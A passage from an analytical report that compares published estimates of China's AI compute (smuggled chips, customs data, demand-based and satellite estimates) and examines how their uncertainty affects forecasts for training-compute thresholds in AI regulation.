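
The narrower interval is hard to justify. Averaging two estimates reduces error when they are wrong for unrelated reasons, but both of these depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the chips reported by the Financial Times may include some of Supermicro's. One could instead pick one of the two models at random for each draw, which treats them as competing estimates. With the same weights, this would give a median of about 590,000 H100e and an interval from roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million.

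The alternative also weakens Epoch AI's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e. The chance of a lower total is about one in six under the alternative, compared with about 6% under Epoch AI's combined distribution.

### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first of these models in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. As a separate check, its researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

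ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI also adapted part of the CNAS method for its resale model, so the three estimates are not independent.

| | 2024 chips | 2024 H100e | 2025 chips | 2025 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | 136,000 | 103,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
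| Difference | 24% | 54% | 30% | 54% |

The estimates agree better on the number of chips than on computing power because they assume different mixes of chip models. For 2024, CNAS assumed that a third of the chips were old A100s, about twice the share Epoch AI assumed. For 2025, ChinaTalk's figures work out to 1.44 H100 equivalents per chip and Epoch AI's to 1.71. If all the non-Blackwell chips were H100s or H200s, Blackwells made up about 29% of the chips in ChinaTalk's estimate and 47% of those in Epoch AI's.

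Epoch AI's higher Blackwell share has better support, since the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both describe substantial quantities of these chips. Using Epoch AI's chip mix would raise ChinaTalk's 2025 figure to about 370,000 H100e and close roughly a third of the gap.

ChinaTalk's cumulative total also contains a conversion error. It adds the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 to 312,000 H100e for 2025, which treats every chip in the CNAS estimate as an H100. Converting the A100s properly would lower the total from 452,000 H100e to about 415,000.

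The Supermicro indictment alone led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate of smuggled chips for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The estimate came from a simulation, and after the news ChinaTalk raised the minimum amount of smuggling the simulation allowed. This removed the lowest outcomes and so increased the median.

A new case should usually raise the estimate by less than its own size, because the earlier estimate already included an allowance for undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's median rose by 72,000 H100e, about half of what Epoch AI attributes to the case. If the detection rate stayed at 25%, the diversion model would instead add about 32,000 H100e for each newly alleged 10,000, even after the discount for inaccurate reports. An estimator who adds newly discovered cases from 2024 or 2025 should therefore also raise the detection rate, since investigators have now found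 a larger share of the smuggled chips.

### Customs records

Trade data provide a check that doesn't depend on a detection rate. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China, which leaves $3.2 billion unexplained. Chinese importers have little reason to hide these servers from their own customs officers, but an exporter breaking the rules has a strong reason not to declare them.

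If the whole gap consisted of H100 servers at $35,000 per chip, it would equal about 91,000 H100e. If it consisted of Blackwell servers at $45,000 per chip, it would equal 180,000. But smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and if the declared values include such a markup, the H100 figure could be as low as 45,000. The gap could therefore account for between 7% and 27% of Epoch AI's total.

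Some or all of the gap could also be innocent:

- Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear in China's data as a Malaysian import and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong.
- H20 servers were legal until April 2025, and some may have taken this route.
- Many servers contain no AI chips.

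A monthly breakdown would help to separate these explanations, because legal H20 shipments should have mostly disappeared after April 2025.

Malaysia's own imports are weaker evidence of smuggling, because the country has plenty of data centers where the chips could be installed. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) describes fears that Malaysia was becoming a transit point for China. But Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, about half of it serving the Chinese market. The $6.45 billion of chips that Malaysia bought from Taiwan in early 2025 would need only about a fifth of the total capacity, assuming Blackwell servers that draw 2 kilowatts per chip.

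### Purchase records and individual shipments

C4ADS (2026), a US research organization that investigates illicit networks, searched public documents for evidence of smuggled chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

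At the universities' average price of $30,000 per chip, the shipments contained around 450 chips. The two sets together total about 500 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The findings are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but they provide almost no information about how many do.

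*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) examines a larger set of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The records include A800s and H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so some of these chips may have come from stock imported legally before then. Counting those chips as smuggled would count them twice, because the legal total already includes them.

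### Cases since 2025

Malaysian officials have intercepted at least two shipments in 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes the seizure in June of 72 servers worth about US$13 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another in October. If both shipments were Blackwell servers at $45,000 per chip, they would contain about 560 chips in total, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled in 2025. The seized chips don't belong in an estimate of China's stock because they never arrived.

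A case in Singapore could be larger. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges in November 2026 over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. A server found in Shanghai is a more direct sign that chips have reached China through Southeast Asia. Its maker, Gigabyte, had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

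Nvidia now accepts that smuggling happens. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He gave no estimate of the amount in his prepared remarks (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said in those remarks that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Nvidia is still investigating.

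The governments involved have not resolved the Megaspeed case either. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence but investigations were continuing. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether any of the chips left the country, and the Malaysian prime minister said in November that there had been no indication that they had.

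CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A credible census could replace Epoch AI's range of zero to 50,000 missing chips with a count. It would need to match serial numbers against import records, because otherwise chips that Megaspeed bought later could be counted in place of missing ones.

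## Adding up the parts and checking the total

ChinaTalk's total for China at about the end of 2025 is the sum of four estimates. The table lists them by the width of their 90% intervals, which shows how much uncertainty each adds.

| Part | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million | 1.15 million |
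| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 540,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 175,000 |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 3.0 million |

Smuggled chips have the smallest median estimate but nearly the widest interval. Legal imports have about the same median and a far narrower interval. Most of the uncertainty about legal imports comes from the A100, the only main model among them that Nvidia didn't design for China.

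The interval for Chinese production mainly reflects uncertainty about how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e. Applying the stricter FP8 rule to these chips gives 550,000 H100e, close to the interval's low end.

### Why the intervals can't simply be added

The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the interval ChinaTalk published for the total. Adding the ends is correct only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. Each part has a one in twenty chance of exceeding the top of its interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four do is one in 160,000.

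For independent errors, a better approximation is to square the distance from each median to the end of its interval, add the squares and take the square root:

distance above the median = √(110,000² + 893,000² + 196,000² + 774,000²) ≈ 1.2 million

The same calculation for the low ends gives about 600,000. The total's interval would then be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, about 60% as wide as the published one. The smallest uncertainties barely affect this interval. Even if Nvidia published its exact sales to China, it would narrow by less than 1%.

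ChinaTalk seems to have added the ends of the two years' intervals for smuggled chips too. The interval it cites from CNAS for 2024 is 17,500 to 780,000 chips, and its own for 2025 is 176,000 to 565,000 H100e. The lower ends add up to 193,500 and the upper ends to 1.345 million, exactly the figures in the table. If the errors for the two years were independent, the combined interval would be about 270,000 to 1.14 million.

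Assuming that errors are independent can make an interval too narrow. Epoch AI's resale model faces this problem with time periods as well as with vendors, because it splits 2025 into the months before, during and after the ban on H20 sales. Suppose the estimates for three equal periods could each be wrong by 60% either way. If the errors were independent, the estimate for the whole year could be wrong by only about 35%, but one bad assumption affecting all three periods could make it wrong by the full 60%. Epoch AI therefore applied a shared random error to all three periods, and made it large enough that the 2025 estimate was as uncertain as the 2024 one.

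Some of the errors in ChinaTalk's four parts are probably correlated. The estimates of rented and smuggled compute both include an allowance for undiscovered activity, and someone who underestimates how well Chinese buyers hide their rentals may also underestimate how well they hide smuggling. Other errors offset each other. If Megaspeed's missing chips are still in Malaysia and Chinese companies rent them, they belong under rented capacity instead of smuggled chips, and the total stays the same. The most reasonable interval is therefore wider than 2.2 to 4.0 million but narrower than 1.8 to 4.8 million.

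### Estimating the total from demand

The day after it published this sum, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, based on workloads instead of chips. Corvino estimated how much computing China needs for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and training, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
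| Inference running at any moment | Sum of the workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed | Inference plus training | 558,000 |
| Whole fleet | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The largest inference workload is business customers' use of AI models, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino started with an OpenAI report that about 200 organizations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which take about 41,000 H100e to serve at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour. Corvino then added rough allowances for other American companies and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the US level. By comparison, 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000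 H100e. Corvino is least confident in the estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

The training figure starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half, arguing that Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute, and then estimated how much training other Chinese developers do. The result equals about 71 such runs a year. The 2,336 hours per chip come from assuming that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization.

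The last step multiplies the result by five, on the assumption that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

| Share of the fleet that is busy | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

The article says each percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100e, but that is the average between 10% and 30%. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 507,000, from 20% to 21% by 133,000, and from 29% to 30% by 64,000.

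A more serious problem is that the calculation counts idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, as the article defines it, the estimator should divide only the working chips by it. These are the 237,000 H100e running inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 training models. Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

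The 20% could instead mean the share of chips that companies have put into service. In that case, 80% of China's compute would be in transit, in storage or otherwise held back. That is hard to believe because Chinese companies were renting large amounts of capacity abroad and Chinese chip designers were soon able to raise their prices.

Corvino may also have missed a lot of demand. The estimate implies that all American business customers together needed about 125,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million for all purposes. Research, failed experiments and consumer products probably account for much of the difference, and they are also hard for outsiders to count in China.

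Another weakness is that the busy share can't be treated as fixed, as Corvino's growth scenarios show. If Chinese inference grew fivefold in 2026 and the busy share stayed at 20%, China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's total would reach only about 5.5 million, even after adding a year of Chinese production and the licensed H200s and doubling both smuggled and rented compute. Companies would therefore have to use their chips more intensively.

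ChinaTalk says its two authors didn't compare results until both had finished, and there is no reason to doubt it. The match is still weak evidence, because the demand estimate's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million covers most of the supply estimate's interval and would have seemed to confirm almost any total in it. If the result were equally likely to fall anywhere in the demand range on a log scale, it would land within 10% of 2.8 million nearly one time in five. The demand estimate is more useful as a minimum. If its workloads are roughly right, China can't have much less than half a million H100e, but none of the supply estimates are that low.

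### Lists of known clusters

Researchers can also count the places where AI chips run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%.

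The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies widely by owner and chip. It includes about 43% of Meta's H100s but only 3% of ByteDance's comparable chips and none of Tencent's. It contains 20 to 37% of all H100s produced by the end of 2024, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and no H20s, the most common Nvidia chip in China. Companies that sell computing power have a reason to advertise their clusters, while Chinese owners may prefer to avoid attention from American regulators.

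Uneven coverage distorts comparisons between countries. The listed US lead over China is 5 to 1. If the list covered 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the true lead would be 2.5 to 1. With the coverage rates reversed, it would be 10 to 1.

Pilz and colleagues tested their Chinese coverage against estimates from IDC, a market research firm. They found 146 exaflops at 16 bits as of the end of 2024, 20% of IDC's 725. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* uses the same database but shows 349 exaflops for China at about the same date, or 48% of IDC's total. Pilz and colleagues left out planned systems, possible duplicates and doubtful reports, keeping 470 of 825 entries. The Federal Reserve may have kept more entries, or used a later version with more Chinese systems. Its notes still put worldwide coverage at 10 to 20%.

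IDC's figures also offer a rough check on the supply estimates. Its 725 exaflops equal about 733,000 H100e. Legal purchases of Nvidia chips by then came to about 380,000 H100e. Huawei added 180,000 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database, and Epoch AI's smuggling model adds 159,000. The sum is about 720,000, within 2% of IDC's figure.

The match is less convincing when the estimates are compared over time. IDC put China's stock at 260 exaflops, or 263,000 H100e, at the end of 2022, when legal purchases of A100s were only 62,000. It probably included older and weaker chips that the supply estimates leave out. Over the next two years, IDC's total grew by 470,000 H100e. Legal Nvidia purchases and Huawei's chips account for about 500,000, and smuggled chips would raise that to 660,000. IDC may therefore have missed most of the smuggled chips, and the older chips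 may have made up the difference in its total by chance.

### Satellite images and the Horinger data center

Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* page now describes this list as deprecated and directs readers to a newer database, which relies heavily on satellite images and building permits. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much computing it can support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the new database gives two main formulas:

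IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow that works out to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

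Such close matches are unusual. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest known AI data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power.

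| Date | Building added | Total H100e | Total IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 |

To judge whether each building was running, Epoch AI looked for details such as moving fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 apart from several cooling towers. In March 2026 it still had a crane above it and no visible vapor, and Epoch AI didn't count it as running until May. A count of structurally complete buildings would have included it more than a year too early.

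The compute estimate depends even more on the type of chip than on the power. At Horinger, each H100e needs about 2.1 kilowatts because Epoch AI thinks the site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, which do much less work per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. If an analyst assumed Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each, the same 170 megawatts would support about 215,000 H100e. If the analyst kept the Ascend chips but the power estimate was off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the result would be between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e.

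Epoch AI also assumes that servers fill 76% of the racks, a rate reported for the whole Horinger New Area, not for Huawei's buildings. If the racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a capacity of up to 286 megawatts. The 216 megawatts forecast for December is about 76% of that, so the assumption probably explains the difference.

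Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. That comparison is good evidence about the largest sites in each country but little evidence about national totals. At the end of 2025, Horinger's one running building held less than 3% of the 700,000 H100e that Huawei had sold. Epoch AI forecasts another 880,000 for 2026, which would bring Huawei's total to about 1.6 million. Horinger's current 81,000 H100e is about 5% of that total. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site with 123,000 H100e, which also uses 910Cs and possibly belongs to ByteDance. Together, the two sites would account for only 13% of Huawei's total.

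Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. Epoch calculated this share by comparing the database with its own estimates of chip sales. Dividing the compute at known sites by 46% would therefore reproduce the sales estimate rather than confirm it.

### Estimates that share inputs

Many of the published estimates draw on one another. Most of ChinaTalk's inputs come from other researchers.

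| Part of ChinaTalk's total | H100e | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | SemiAnalysis and other analysts, through Epoch AI |
| Smaller Chinese designers | 204,000 | Company reports |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | CNAS |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 | ChinaTalk's simulation, similar to CNAS's |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | ChinaTalk's simulation |

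About 41% of ChinaTalk's total comes through Epoch AI, which is why the matching part of that total is so close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies openly own. The agreement therefore adds almost no support to either figure.

Estimates of Huawei's chips show how one count can appear in several sources. Epoch AI rounded the 2025 counts by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis to 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. Adding Epoch's 2024 figures of 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs gives totals of 600,000 and 650,000, the same numbers as in ChinaTalk's article. A reader who found all three sources might mistake them for three separate counts.

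An error in the original estimate would affect all three. If Bernstein's lower estimate for 2025 is right, Huawei produced about 390,000 H100e that year, not 530,000, and ChinaTalk's total is about 5% too high.

The smuggling estimates overlap in a similar way, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on CNAS. Epoch AI also received feedback on its report from the CNAS and ChinaTalk authors. The feedback probably removed some mistakes, but it makes the estimates less independent.

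A figure's meaning can also change when another publication repeats it. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) says the United States "controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute" and puts China at 15%, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve and dating the figures to 2025–26. Pilz and colleagues found those shares in March 2025 among the systems on their list, which covered at most a fifth of world capacity. The shares describe where the systems were, and Pilz and colleagues warn that location doesn't necessarily show who uses them. The Federal Reserve got its data from the same database, so citing both sources adds no evidence.

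A simple formula shows how much shared inputs matter. If two equally uncertain estimates have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by:

√((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

With independent errors (ρ = 0), an uncertainty of 40% falls to 28%. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 38%.

The best independent checks cover the chips inside China, which make up 1.8 million H100e of ChinaTalk's total. China's official figure, about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit performance, doesn't appear to use any of these researchers' data. Epoch AI's customs-based share implies roughly 2 million, though for a somewhat different period. No comparable check exists for rented capacity, which has the widest interval of the four parts.

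### A checklist for judging a published total

1. Find out whose compute the total covers, the date it describes and the unit. Two totals that differ on any of these may both be right.
2. Add up the low ends and the high ends of the parts. If the sums match the published interval, it is probably too wide. If the estimator combined the parts in a simulation, check whether it allowed for errors that move together.
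3. Look for a number that stands in for things nobody has observed, such as a detection rate, a multiplier for undiscovered rentals or the share of chips that are busy. Recalculate the total with half and with twice that number.
4. If the total comes from a list of known sites, look for the coverage in each country. An average for the world isn't enough to compare two countries.
5. Check for double counting. The same chip may appear as both smuggled and rented, and a calculation may allow for idle time twice.
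6. Trace the largest inputs back to whoever first estimated them, and count estimates with the same origin as one.
7. Compare growth as well as the level. Two estimates can agree in one year because their errors happen to cancel.
8. Compare the total with what is physically possible. It has to be large enough to run the known workloads, and it can't exceed what chipmakers have produced.

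## What the disagreement does to forecasts behind compute thresholds

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. This uncertainty matters a great deal for some rules and very little for others, because each kind of rule requires different information. Governments set thresholds on the compute used to train a model, the speed of a chip, and the number of chips a country or company may receive.

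### Thresholds on models, chips and quantities

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), AI laws have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. FLOP/s measures computing speed instead.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a possible systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the Act in 2026 but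 kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force in September.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so a compute forecast alone can't show how many companies those duties will cover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that New York was considering its own law when California's passed.

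US export controls are based on limits on chip performance, measured as total processing performance (TPP). An official can apply such a limit using the manufacturer's specifications, and needs an estimate of the national compute stock only to judge what the limit achieves.

Quantity limits cap the number of chips a buyer or country can get. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May, would have capped most countries at about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. More recently, the H200 licenses for ByteDance and Tencent reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each.

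### From a stock to a training run

To get from a national stock to the size of a training run, a forecaster multiplies several numbers:

training compute = stock × share used for training × share of that in one run × speed × utilization × duration

Utilization is the proportion of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. At 16 bits and 40% utilization, one H100e running for 90 days contributes:

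989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A developer therefore needs about 3,250 H100e to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The table compares the requirement for each threshold with China's stock at the end of 2025.

| Training compute | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of 1.8 million | Share of 2.8 million | Share of 4.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
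| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.25 million | 181% | 116% | 68% |

The disagreement about China's total compute hardly matters for the thresholds now in law, because even the lowest estimate is 55 times what a 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs. It becomes decisive only around 10²⁸ FLOP, where a run would be impossible with 1.8 million H100 equivalents but possible, in principle, with 4.8 million.

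Single sites are already large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Huawei's Horinger campus, with an estimated 81,000 H100e, could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 20%. These figures are theoretical because Huawei's customers may use the site mainly for inference, and long training runs on Ascend chips have been difficult.

By the same arithmetic, a 10²⁶ run would take about 217,000 H20s, nearly seven times as many chips as with H100s. China's 1.5 million H20s would be enough for almost seven such runs at once if the network connecting them were fast enough. A limit on chip speed therefore makes large runs more expensive and harder to organize, but it doesn't rule them out.

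Training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A country with more than a million H100e can therefore produce a widely used model that stays well below the threshold.

### How far the stock shifts a crossing date

If a country's compute grows steadily, a higher or lower starting stock moves the date at which it can support a run of a given size:

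shift in months = 12 × ln(high estimate ÷ low estimate) ÷ ln(growth per year)

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers has grown by 2.5 times a year. The top of ChinaTalk's interval is 2.7 times the bottom, so moving from one end to the other shifts a forecast by about 10 months at the faster growth rate and 13 months at the slower one.

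An example needs two more assumptions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute, which implies that 20% goes to training. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so the largest run gets another 20%. Applying both shares to China gives these dates for having enough compute to start a 10²⁷ run:

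| China's stock at the end of 2025 | Growth of 3.3 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million H100e | April 2027 | August 2027 |
| 2.8 million H100e | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| 4.8 million H100e | June 2026 | July 2026 |

China's stock may be growing more slowly than either rate. ChinaTalk's total would only about double in 2026, even with generous assumptions about smuggling and rentals. At that rate, the same interval would shift the forecast date for crossing a threshold by 17 months.

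The dates in the table are also probably too early. Under the same assumptions, a stock of 2.8 million H100e means the largest Chinese run could already have used 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's list of large models, which stops in mid-2025, the largest Chinese entry with a compute estimate is GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10²⁵. Even if China's stock had been only half as large in mid-2025, the formula would give nearly five times the GLM-4-Plus figure. Chinese developers may have spread their compute over more projects than assumed, used their chips less efficiently or kept larger runs secret.

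If spreading explains the whole gap, the largest Chinese run got about 4% of the country's training compute, not 20%. The next table compares that uncertainty with the others.

| Number in the chain | Plausible range | High ÷ low | Shift at 3.3 times a year | Shift at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock | 1.8–4.8 million H100e | 2.7 | 10 months | 13 months |
| Share used for training | 20–50% | 2.5 | 9 months | 12 months |
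| Share of training compute in the largest run | 4–20% | 5 | 16 months | 21 months |
| Utilization | 20–60% | 3 | 11 months | 14 months |
| Duration | 100–270 days | 2.7 | 10 months | 13 months |
| Precision | 16 or 8 bits | 2 | 7 months | 9 months |

The ranges for utilization and duration come from Epoch AI, which also cites an earlier argument that compute should stay split fairly evenly between training and inference. Training for 270 days instead of 100 lets a developer start 10 months earlier, but the run takes almost six months longer to finish, which offsets part of that head start.

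If the errors are independent, the six ranges combine to an uncertainty of about 27 months at the faster growth rate. Knowing China's stock exactly would reduce this to about 25 months. The combined range is probably somewhat too wide, because the 4% may partly reflect low utilization, but knowing the stock would still narrow it by only about two months.

Even when estimates of the stock agree, as ChinaTalk's two do, the amount of compute used for training can remain very uncertain. If 20% of the 2.8 million H100e trained models all year, they would supply 4.9 billion H100e-hours, but in Corvino's demand-based estimate, Chinese developers use 298 million for training, about a sixteenth as much. A single 10²⁶ FLOP run at 40% utilization needs about 70 million H100e-hours, which is 1.4% of the larger total and nearly a quarter of the smaller one.

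Uncertainty about growth matters more the further away a threshold is. A country that needs ten times its current compute would reach the threshold in 23 months if its compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, and in 30 months if the factor is 2.5. If it needs a hundred times its current compute, it would take 46 or 60 months, so the gap grows from 7 to 14 months.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the total stock of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. Longer runs and better utilization can explain some of the difference, but developers have probably also put a growing share of the world's chips into their largest runs.

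Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run 1,000 times larger would need about 5 × 10²⁹, or about 160 million H100e for 90 days. If the world's stock grows from 20 million H100e at 3.3 times a year, such a run would occupy 2% of it at the end of 2030, compared with 8% if the stock grows at 2.5 times a year. The world would have enough chips in either case, but a developer might not be able to pay for or power that many in one run.

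### Forecasts of how many models will cross

A regulator usually wants to know how many models will exceed a threshold, which can't be worked out from the size of the largest run alone. In May 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast for "notable" models, meaning those that were highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically significant or the best at some task. A base model and its later versions count as one model.

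The forecast starts with money instead of a national stock:

1. Project the spending on the largest training cluster, and convert it into computing power using chip prices and speeds. For example, a $10 billion cluster at $36,000 per H100, including servers and networking, would have about 278,000 chips.
2. Multiply by utilization and duration. At 40% for 100 days, those chips would do about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
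3. Project how many notable models developers will release each year, and how many of them will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.
4. Spread the remaining models over smaller sizes in the proportions seen since 2010, and count those above the threshold.

Epoch AI ran the model with three sets of assumptions.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
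| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
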